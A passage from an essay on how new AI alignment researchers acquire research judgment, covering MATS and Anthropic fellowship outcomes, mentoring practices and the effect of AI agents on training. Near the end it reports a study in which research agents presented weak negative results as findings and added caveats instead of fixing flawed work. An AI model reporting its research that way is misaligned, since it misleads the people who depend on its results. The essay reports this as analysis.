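Wentworth mentored teams in programmes including MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security). MATS has supported over 500 researchers and more than 100 mentors since late 2021, according to *Applying to MATS* (2026). It has now moved to three fellowships a year (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*). The current ten-week fellowship began in Berkeley and London on 28 September, and the next, in January, will last twelve weeks.

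MATS's *Frequently asked questions* tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. At that minimum, a fellow in a twelve-week cohort gets 12 hours with her mentor in 480 hours of work. Checkhov spent 90 hours in the Glasgow laboratory in one week.

Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps with plans and stalled projects, and fellows share offices, meals and housing with each other. In one biosecurity group, a postdoc or doctoral student also gives feedback about once a week. Feldon and colleagues found that biology students improved more when postdocs were active in their laboratory, so this feedback may help as much as another hour with the mentor.

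Mentors at MATS differ in how much they let fellows decide. Mentors working on cybersecurity benchmarks set the project's direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose almost anything in the area, subject to agreement, but won't debug their code. Mentors from the AI company Anthropic pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before they state their preferences.

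Anthropic also runs a Fellows Program, which it originally announced as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Fellows now stay for four months, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic says that mentors pitch ideas here too, and that fellows choose a project and shape it with the mentor.

Pitching avoids Wentworth's mistake of giving beginners too much freedom. But someone who picks from a mentor's list gets little practice at rejecting bad ideas, because the mentor has presumably thrown most of them out already. Chess students who train on selected positions have a similar problem.

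The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit trying to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, recruits fellows through MATS but has them work in its own offices. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and often two or three, and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. This is the closest of these arrangements to a laboratory placement, because fellows can overhear how people choose and abandon ideas. Physicists who visited other laboratories to learn about the TEA laser could also see one firing. ARC is still working towards the explanations it wants, so it can't give its fellows the same proof that its methods work.

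The way MATS gives fellows independence is closer to a residency than to a placement. At the end of the main programme, fellows can apply for funding to continue their research for another 6 to 12 months. They need their mentor's endorsement, and MATS also has reviewers assess their work blind. MATS expects fellows who stay on to be highly autonomous.

That makes the endorsement a kind of entrustment, but much coarser than a surgical supervisor's. A research mentor has seen the fellow do perhaps one project, and endorses her to run the next one largely by herself. Few fellows fail at this stage, which is far less selective than Halsted's pyramid. About 75% of fellows continue, and MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply, so if both figures describe the same cohorts, over 90% of fellows apply.

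### Papers and jobs

In 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four cohorts what they had done since. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* covers 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the 72, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or AI control (preventing harm from AI systems that may be misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since joining MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong.

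People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it. The true share would be about 36% instead of 78% if none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on alignment, and about 90% if all of them were. It is very likely somewhere between these extremes, but the survey data aren't enough to determine where.

*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* follows a smaller group, the 36 fellows who continued after one main programme. Three quarters had published a paper, forum post or code. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, though 17% had not yet found a job. More recently, *Applying to MATS* reports that about 80% of all alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but it doesn't give a response rate. It also counts over 160 papers, roughly one for every three alumni.

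At Anthropic, over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% have joined the company. According to an earlier Anthropic job posting, with a deadline in January 2026, over 80% of fellows in the cohorts up to then had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time offers. The newer, lower figures don't show that quality slipped as the programme grew, although it may have. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, and some people turn down job offers, so fewer will join than receive one.

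Many fellows finish a project and find work in the field, which is a good outcome for a short programme. But someone can do both without learning to choose problems or to doubt a result.

In the 2024 alumni survey, 72% of respondents called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, while 82% said the same of their peers. MATS found that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. 78% of respondents thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. Only 8% said that MATS had made it much better, though others may have seen a smaller improvement. MATS seems to help more by giving people the time and company to do research than by transforming their judgment.

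An unsigned 2025 write-up of a later MATS survey lists what alumni thought had helped them. Of the 123 people who chose to respond, 32 mentioned better research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey had no separate question about judgment. The write-up concludes that connections and credentials mattered most, although skill comes first in its list. Both readings are defensible, since résumés, connections and references together got 75 mentions.

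### Who gets in and who vouches for them

MATS fellows were highly selected before they met their mentors. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120, or one in 18, got offers, according to an unsigned analysis that appears to be MATS's own (MATS, 2026). Many of those 120 would probably have entered alignment research anyway, just as the students of future laureates might have done well elsewhere.

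MATS selects partly for taste. Applicants take a research-taste test, and MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compares their scores with mentors' decisions. A randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked for a place outscores a randomly chosen one whom they didn't about 63% of the time. Scores are therefore only modestly related to who gets in, but a mentor still can't assume that a fellow who shows good taste at the end of the programme acquired it there.

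Mentors' ratings of fellows' performance may not be a better measure of judgment than jobs. A mentor who rates a fellow highly on one quality tends to rate her highly on all of them, and a single factor explains 60% to 70% of the variation in the scores. The suspected cause in the analysis is a halo effect, in which a good overall impression influences every rating. A fellow who writes excellent code but has mediocre judgment could easily get high marks for both.

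Applications predict the ratings poorly, explaining between 8% and 34% of the variation depending on the cohort. A coding test that strongly predicted admission in three cohorts had almost no relation to the ratings. The test may measure little that matters in research, but MATS can't be sure because it has mostly admitted high scorers and, like the manager in Hogarth's example, doesn't know how the low scorers would have done.

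MATS could in principle make a better comparison by following applicants on its waiting list. In the summer of 2026, it made 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on the list. The two groups should be fairly similar, so MATS could compare them if most of the waitlisted applicants didn't get a place later. If about half of each group would publish without the fellowship, a comparison of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 22 percentage points in publication rates. MATS could combine several cohorts to detect smaller differences. This would show how the fellowship affects people's careers, but not whether mentors had improved fellows' judgment.

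Employers hire partly on trust, which further complicates the evidence. A letter from a well-known researcher is valuable even if the researcher taught the fellow nothing, as Rose and Shekhar's work on economists suggests. This effect may begin before the fellowship, since references from people at AI safety organisations were the strongest kind in MATS's admissions. Anthropic also gets to watch each fellow for four months before deciding whether to hire her. A high hiring rate could mean that the company chose its fellows well or taught them well.

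A paper written with a mentor is similarly ambiguous. If the mentor proposed the question and steered the project, the paper's success is evidence of the mentor's taste. What a fellow later chooses to work on without the mentor would be better evidence of the fellow's own.

### Is there a practice to absorb?

Nanda, who mentors newcomers, thinks research taste is largely learned, though he thinks talent plays a role too. He compares a beginner's intuition to an untrained neural network, which needs many examples before its outputs are any good. Those examples come slowly in research. A researcher may learn within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but may not know for months whether a project was worth starting.

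Nanda thinks a mentor can speed this up by giving beginners feedback they would otherwise have to wait for. He advises students to predict what their mentor will say before asking. If the answer surprises them, he suggests restating the mentor's reasoning in their own words until they see what they missed. He also advises them to write down predictions about their own projects and review them once the results are in. He expects beginners to get better at judging experiments much sooner than at choosing projects, and tells them to rely on others when choosing a project.

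This is persuasive about how people learn to predict a mentor. Whether that makes them good researchers depends on how often the mentor is right. Suppose a mentor judges 60% of projects correctly. A student who learns to give the mentor's answer every time will also be right 60% of the time. If she agrees with the mentor only 80% of the time, and her disagreements are random, she'll be right 56% of the time. To do better than the mentor, she needs results that show her where the mentor is wrong. Nanda's predictions about projects would eventually provide such results, but only a few a year. He says that his own recommendations have a "decent hit rate", but doesn't give a count.

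A researcher who writes as TsviBT takes a much bleaker view in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) TsviBT tells anyone wondering what alignment research is like that "there's no such thing". The few people who work on the core problems do so in very different ways, and none is close to knowing how to find a solution. A newcomer therefore has no established practice to absorb, and reading everything written on the subject would not give her a list of the right questions, let alone the answers.

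On this view, deference does more harm in alignment than in a mature field. A newcomer inevitably takes many background assumptions from other people. She may work for years before questioning one that determined her whole direction, and by then she may be too committed to change. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey wrote that the best part had been "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Nanda would presumably see this as efficient learning, while TsviBT would want to know which of those beliefs the respondent had since tried to refute.

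TsviBT advises mentors to be firm but abstract, like a climbing coach who tells a climber to try more varied methods instead of telling her where to put her foot. TsviBT doesn't tell newcomers to avoid mentors or ignore what others have learned, but says they should also practise breaking proposals. One person suggests a complete design for a safe and useful AI, and then that person or someone else looks for the reason it can't work. TsviBT wants people to do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. The exercise gives quick feedback because other people can check a flaw once somebody has pointed it out, but failing to find one doesn't show that a design is safe.

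TsviBT admits that the post offers no evidence for any of this, and describes their own mentoring as having had "unknown success". The post also concerns only the hardest part of the field. A student learning to train probes has an established technique to learn, even if nobody knows how to align an AGI.

Wentworth agreed that alignment had no settled methods, but concluded that this made apprenticeship more useful, since a mentor could pass on general skills for working without such methods. His own trial didn't test this, because the practice meant to build those skills never got going.

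One recent study gives some idea of whether alignment researchers agree on what good research looks like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 AI-written research proposals. Four people scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences between proposals with those of the other pair, whom that person had not talked to.

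Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, when coin-tossing would give 50%. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time. Baig and colleagues say that discussion, combined with keeping only strongly confident judgments, raised agreement from 53% to 68%. But agreement among strongly confident judgments was already 59% before the discussions, and the rise to 68% could be chance, with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after. The 68% is still clearly better than coin-tossing, so the researchers did share some standards when they felt sure.

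The researchers also worked fast, averaging about six minutes per proposal before the discussions. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that this wasn't enough time to form a considered opinion. Some disagreements came from misreading, while others were about whether a technique would work. The proposals may also have been too similar to rank. When the confident researchers saw a large difference in quality between two answers to the same question, the others agreed 83% of the time, but there were only 19 such comparisons.

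TsviBT could take the low agreement as a sign that even empirical alignment research has little common practice to absorb. Nanda could reply that people with so little experience are still acquiring taste, and that senior mentors would agree more, but Baig and colleagues didn't test senior mentors separately. Even if senior mentors agreed, they might have learned the same opinions from one another, and would then pass them on to their students.

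TsviBT suggests finding out who can contribute to the core problems by paying newcomers to investigate them from scratch for one to four years. Those who can't get funding could take an ordinary job and spend five hours a week on the problems. TsviBT has suggested this to about ten people and doesn't know whether it has worked for any of them, but suspects that most people who take a job in AI safety end up adopting their employer's opinions.

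## Which practices carry over to alignment research?

A mentor who meets a fellow for twelve hours over a whole project can't offer as much contact as a surgical residency, or even as Checkhov's week in Glasgow. The mentor can still borrow individual practices from laboratory science, surgery and chess. Each practice depends on conditions that only some kinds of alignment work meet, so one may be worth copying for debugging but useless for choosing a project.

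### Working beside someone who has done it

Visitors to a laser laboratory could trust what they learned because the laser fired. An alignment mentor can offer similar proof for technical work, for instance by training a probe that holds up on new data or finding an objective that someone else hid in a model. The usual weekly meeting wastes much of this advantage because the fellow hears her mentor's opinion of her work but rarely watches him produce results.

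A recording is an easy way to change that. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda (2022) filmed himself testing whether a toy language model could learn the order of its input without being given the positions. The film includes 15 minutes of him trying to work out why training keeps going wrong. In the comments, a group of five describe pausing it to predict what he would do next. Another viewer realised that they had run their own experiments without any theory of what the network was doing, so they had made interesting pictures and then not known what to ask. A third thought they had found the cause of the training problem, a "max" where Nanda needed a "min". Viewers' comments are weak evidence of learning, but they describe things that papers usually leave out.

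Nanda picked a small, self-contained question because it would make a good recording, and said he wouldn't have published the recording if it had been too messy. Viewers therefore see how he works on a question, but not how he decides that one is worth six months of work. Watching him decide would help them only if he chooses better than they do, and hardly any mentor has a track record that shows this. Working beside a practitioner carries over in part, since it suits learning technique and checking results, but nobody has yet shown that it suits learning to choose problems.

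### Learning from people slightly ahead

Biology students improved more when postdocs joined their laboratory's discussions. Postdocs are near-peers who can be wrong themselves, so learning from them works where mistakes show up quickly. Most empirical alignment work meets this condition, because researchers usually notice a bad data split or a broken training loop within days.

Programmes already seat fellows together, so the main change needed is to give someone the job of helping newcomers. To be certified, surgical residents must guide a junior resident through 25 operations. Similarly, a fellow who stays on after the main programme could spend an afternoon a week with a newcomer, and the fellow's mentor could take this into account when deciding how much independence to give the fellow.

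Someone who has finished one project can't know from experience which projects tend to work out. She may also have picked up the same bad habits a year earlier from the mentor she shares with the newcomer. But newcomers spend most of their first weeks on technique and debugging, and for these, the practice of learning from a slightly more experienced colleague carries over to alignment research.

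### Saying how hard it was

Collins suggested that scientists report how many attempts a difficult result took, so that others would know how long to persist. Scientists can do this if they keep count and are willing to look clumsy. Alignment researchers can keep count more easily than Collins's physicists could, because software can log every run.

In *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, Kwa posted notes on his alignment projects every few days in late 2023. He thought junior researchers got poor feedback and were repeating one another's mistakes. In one project, he altered KataGo, a program that plays Go, to make it choose the worst moves. The early results were promising, with a small change to the network making it play almost the worst possible move. Then he looked at what it was doing and found that it just played in one of two corners. By then he had done about 14 days of work, and he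 wished he had checked earlier.

He could continue the project after the discovery by forbidding moves near the edge of the board and training again. A finished paper would probably include that restriction but leave out the lost fortnight, which is what would teach a newcomer to look at the moves first.

The number of attempts can mean opposite things in different fields. In Glasgow, mistakes lowered the reading, so a long run of failures before a high reading gave other physicists a reason to keep trying. In machine learning, someone who tries 20 useless variations of a method has about a 64% chance that at least one will pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, so a large number of attempts is a reason to doubt the result.

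The practice therefore carries over to alignment research with three additions. Researchers should count runs that failed because something was broken separately from runs that worked but gave a disappointing answer. They should also report whether the final result held on data that nobody had used to select it, and how many hours of human attention it took, since an AI agent can easily run 150 experiments in two days.

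### Entrusting tasks one by one

An attending surgeon watches a resident do a task several times before entrusting her with it, and he can take over if she gets into trouble. Many research tasks come up often enough for a mentor to watch a fellow in the same way. A failed experiment also rarely harms anyone, and the fellow can run it again. The risk comes later, when someone decides a result is real and others build on it. Mentors should therefore be stricter about who may make claims than about who may run experiments.

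MATS mentors already make one large decision about how much to trust a fellow when they endorse her for an extension. Setting a separate level of supervision for each research task is only a proposal, and the practice would carry over only in part. A fellow may debug 50 runs during a project but chooses the next project once, so her mentor would have to trust her with that choice on almost no evidence. In conceptual work he may have no evidence at all, since he often can't tell whether her earlier arguments were right.

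### Reviewing failures together

A morbidity and mortality conference always has cases to discuss because people notice complications such as bleeding, but a wrong research result may look exactly like a success. A research group that reviewed only its known failures would discuss crashes and missed deadlines, and would seldom discover that a result in one of its papers was an artefact. The group should also pick some successful projects at random and have someone try to show that their results are wrong.

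Alignment researchers publish post-mortems. Besides Wentworth's remarks on his apprenticeship, the forum posts collected on the *Research Taste* page include retrospectives on a pilot training programme (January 2025) and on the first research in a project incubator (May 2026). But people choose whether to write post-mortems, so the published ones are probably a more selective sample than the cases discussed at a regular meeting.

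A group could discuss recent failures by AI agents without embarrassing anyone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and clearly rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and, for one of the papers, the agent's detailed logs.

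A group could read such a log up to the tenth hour, by which time both agents had given up their most ambitious aims, and then each write down what the agent should do next. But agents don't fail quite as people do. Both of these agents left more than half of their budget for using the AI model unspent, which a nervous fellow is unlikely to do.

Failure reviews carry over in part to empirical work, if the group also reviews apparent successes. They can help little with conceptual work, where people may not agree that anything has failed.

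### Writing down decisions before the outcome

A chess student who covers the moves of a recorded game has to choose a move, and a reason for it, before she sees what was played. A researcher can do the same with an experiment if the result will arrive while she still remembers her reasoning. She has to record more herself than the chess student does, because a chess game comes with a complete list of moves, while a project's code and results don't show which options she rejected.

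Kwa's journal comes close to an annotated chess game. In one entry he estimates that an algorithm will take two days to write, and two days later he notes that the basic version is finished. He doesn't give probabilities for his results, so a reader can't tell how surprised he was when something went wrong.

One surprise went the opposite way from the one in the Go project. Kwa was testing a method for finding circuits, the connections inside a network that carry out a task. He tried it on a small network whose circuit was supposed to have 11 connections, and it found a circuit with only two that performed almost perfectly. He suspected a bug and spent much of a week confused, writing more tests, but the two connections were enough. One component gave the same output for every valid input, so the test result was the same whether or not the circuit included it.

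Kwa checked too late in the first case and distrusted a correct result in the second. Reading both cases would probably teach a newcomer more about when to be suspicious than the advice to "always check surprising results". Kwa also invited criticism, as Botvinnik advised chess players to do, but the *Research Taste* page lists only one comment on the journal, so a fellow may do better to show her notes to one person who has agreed to read them.

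If a new researcher's own results come too slowly, she can practise predicting other people's. A mentor could turn the pairs of ideas that Wen and colleagues used into an exercise. Their trained language model also correctly predicted 63.6% of results for unpublished ideas, so at least some of the cues seem to apply to new work.

Annotating decisions carries over well to experiments. It carries over only partly to choosing projects, because researchers see so few outcomes, and it doesn't carry over to most conceptual work, which has no outcome to compare with the prediction.

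### Twelve weeks with a probe

Suppose the junior researcher with the probe has twelve weeks instead of eight. Her mentor starts with a list of five tasks and uses the American Board of Surgery's four levels of trust. At the first level, limited participation, she watches or helps. Under direct supervision, someone works through the task with her. Under indirect supervision, she works alone, but someone checks the work before anyone relies on it. At the last level, practice ready, she can do the task and tell her mentor afterwards. The list and the decision that follows are invented.

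| Task | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–8 | Weeks 9–12 | What would earn her more freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out why a training run fails | Direct | Indirect | Practice ready | She can explain the cause as well as fix it |
| Building a control data set | Direct | Indirect | Practice ready | She finds a flaw that her mentor planted |
| Checking an AI agent's code and results | Limited | Direct | Indirect | She catches inserted errors and doesn't report errors in clean code |
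| Deciding that a surprising result is real | Limited | Direct | Indirect | She predicts how checks will turn out and reports the ones that go against her |
| Choosing the next project | Limited | Limited | Direct | More projects than twelve weeks allow |

The levels are targets, and her mentor should keep her at her current level if there isn't evidence that she's ready for the next. An hour a week isn't enough for him to supervise several tasks directly, so a near-peer could supervise the first three while he concentrates on the last two.

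By the end of week 3, the probe correctly classifies 88% of statements on familiar topics and 84% on new ones. She fills in all but the last two rows of this record before running the check.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | Extend the probe to a larger model (four weeks). Test it on true and false statements matched for length and negation (four days). Drop it and return to the original plan. |
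| Choice and reason | Test it first, because the false statements may differ from the true ones in wording. |
| Predicted result | The probe will still score above 75% on matched statements about new topics. |
| Her probability | 70% |
| Her mentor's probability, written separately | 40% |
| Outcome, week 4 | The probe scores 58% on 400 matched statements. |
| Mentor's comment | A score that hardly drops on new topics often comes from the way people wrote the statements. Before training the next probe, see how well length and negation predict the labels by themselves. That takes ten minutes. |

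She had put the chance of an artefact at 30%. If she had extended an artefact, she would have lost four weeks, or 20 working days. Skipping the check therefore meant an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6 days, while doing it took four. Checking was the right choice even on her optimistic estimate. It would still have been right if the probe had scored 83%, though without the record she might have remembered those four days as a waste.

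Like a good chess annotator's note, the mentor's comment gives her something to try on her next probe. His probability was closer than hers, but one result is very weak evidence of who has better judgment. Even if her 70% was right, probes like this one would still fail three times in ten. At five written predictions a week, she would have 60 by the end of the project, fewer than the 85 needed to identify someone who is right 65% of the time.

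### Judgment or agreement?

In conceptual work, a mentor's verdict may be the only feedback a fellow gets. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) points out that many such tasks lack practical ways to learn from experiment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that human approval of this kind of work doesn't indicate that it is correct, and so isn't enough for training AI agents to do it. There is no obvious reason it would be enough for training people.

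Baig and colleagues showed language models some of their researchers' preferences and asked the models to predict others. The examples made some models more accurate, but the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A fellow who learns from her mentor's approval could pick up similar shortcuts. If her mentor likes probes, she could learn to propose probes, and both of them might think that her taste was improving.

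Agreement with a mentor has some value. A newcomer who can anticipate experienced people's objections will abandon many bad ideas sooner and find it easier to talk to other researchers. But she'll also take on the mentor's mistakes.

A fellow can learn more from her mentor's reasons than from his verdict, especially if they work out what kind of disagreement they are having. Baig and colleagues classified their researchers' disagreements this way. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In another 23% they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment might settle. In 21% they differed over how much importance, tractability and novelty should count, which an experiment can't settle. A fellow has good reason to keep arguing or testing in the first three situations.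 The last is the only one in which she has to choose whether to defer.

Some practice material for conceptual work now exists. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of arguments on AI safety, ethics, decision theory and other subjects. Experts gave each critique separate scores for the centrality of the point it attacks, the strength of the attack, the correctness of its claims and its clarity, among other things. A fellow could practise by rating some critiques before looking at the experts' scores. A close match would show only that she agrees with the experts. Mismatches would be more useful, particularly over correctness, because she could check the claim and might find that an expert was wrong.

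Replacing the mentor's opinion with a number doesn't necessarily help. *TastyBench* tried to measure research taste in language models by how quickly papers collect citations, but says this measure is probably flawed. Citations depend on what other researchers think, so they can reward agreement with those researchers, just as a mentor's opinion can reward agreement with the mentor. A mentor's verdict on conceptual work, given without reasons, therefore does not carry over as a way of teaching judgment. A mentee can still learn from a specific flaw the mentor points out, because she can check it.

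Having several mentors who disagree would probably help a new researcher, mainly by showing her which advice is personal preference. Surgical residents learn this when they change teams and see patients recover under different rules. Taking a vote among mentors would help less. If three mentors are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 65% of the time, and if they all learned from the same people, that gain could disappear.

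She also shouldn't read too much into a disagreement. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, even though many claims in that field are easier to test than those in conceptual alignment work.

Careful second opinions take a lot of time. In the study by Baig and colleagues, each researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and another hour to discuss them with a partner. For four researchers, that comes to ten hours, almost as much as a fellow's total time with her mentor. It may be worth spending some of that time on choosing a project, with the mentors and the fellow all writing down their opinions before anyone speaks. Otherwise, the other mentors are likely to suggest only small changes to the most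 senior person's view.

### If agents run the experiments

AI agents can now write much of the code and run the first experiments. A junior researcher may lose the practice that taught earlier researchers judgment, much as surgical residents lost practice when robots let surgeons operate without their help. She may instead complete many more experiments and learn from each one.

In mid-2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers got overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. They proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, then rejected them based on evidence from small or artificial data sets and presented these weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project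 with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

The agents were good at the tasks people usually give to juniors but bad at the judgment juniors are supposed to acquire by doing them. However, two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were marking, and newer models may do better.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that the work left for people is what a research group's leader does, which makes juniors look like the least productive item in the budget. It cites a study of 62 million workers, which found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI while senior employment kept rising. That study was observational and wasn't about research, but the paper's main warning doesn't depend on it. The warning is that a field that stops training juniors will run out of experienced researchers within a generation, because experienced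 researchers start as juniors.

People had similar worries about earlier tools. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), which raises the concern that AI could short-circuit doctoral training, also gives the counterargument that calculators did not eliminate mathematical reasoning and statistical software did not eliminate quantitative judgment. But schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, as *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out. A calculator also almost never gets a sum wrong, so its user doesn't need to be good at catching errors. Someone relying on the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested would have to notice that the agents' conclusions didn't follow from their evidence.

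An experiment on programmers gives some idea of what juniors could lose. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI chat assistant (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). Those with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster. The difference in scores was about 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them.

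How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took two and a half minutes longer. Four others, who repeatedly asked it to find or check for errors, scored lowest, at 24%, and took the longest. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the best learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also followed a task of at most 35 minutes and tested knowledge of a software library, which is very different from research judgment.

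A fellow who needs a week to code and run an experiment will see 12 results in a twelve-week project. If an agent cuts that to a day, she could see 60. But she won't learn much from them unless she predicts them first and then finds out why when she was wrong, and she'll be tempted to hand that second step to the agent.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that early-career researchers do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they can perform and assess them independently, and then use it more widely. This resembles entrustment, with trainees earning the use of an AI agent. It is a recommendation rather than a finding, and it does not specify which parts build skill. A fellow probably learns a lot about research from working out why a probe fails on new topics, and very little from writing code to load a data set.

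In the twelve-week project, she could spend the first three weeks training the probe largely by hand, starting by reproducing a known result. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* also recommends making such reproduction a core part of research training. After that, an agent could write most of the code, while she predicts each result and tries to diagnose each failure before asking for help. This is also a proposal, but the evidence so far suggests that a fellow who works this way would gain more from agents than she loses, while one who only delegates would probably lose more than she gains.

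Delegating a task to an AI agent will often look better at the time than giving it to a trainee. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) points out that the tasks of a doctorate both produce research and train the researcher. A supervisor under pressure can see the research much sooner than the results of the training. A fellowship can let a trainee spend three weeks on a slow task because it exists partly to train people. A research team with a deadline has much less reason to wait if an agent could do the same work overnight.
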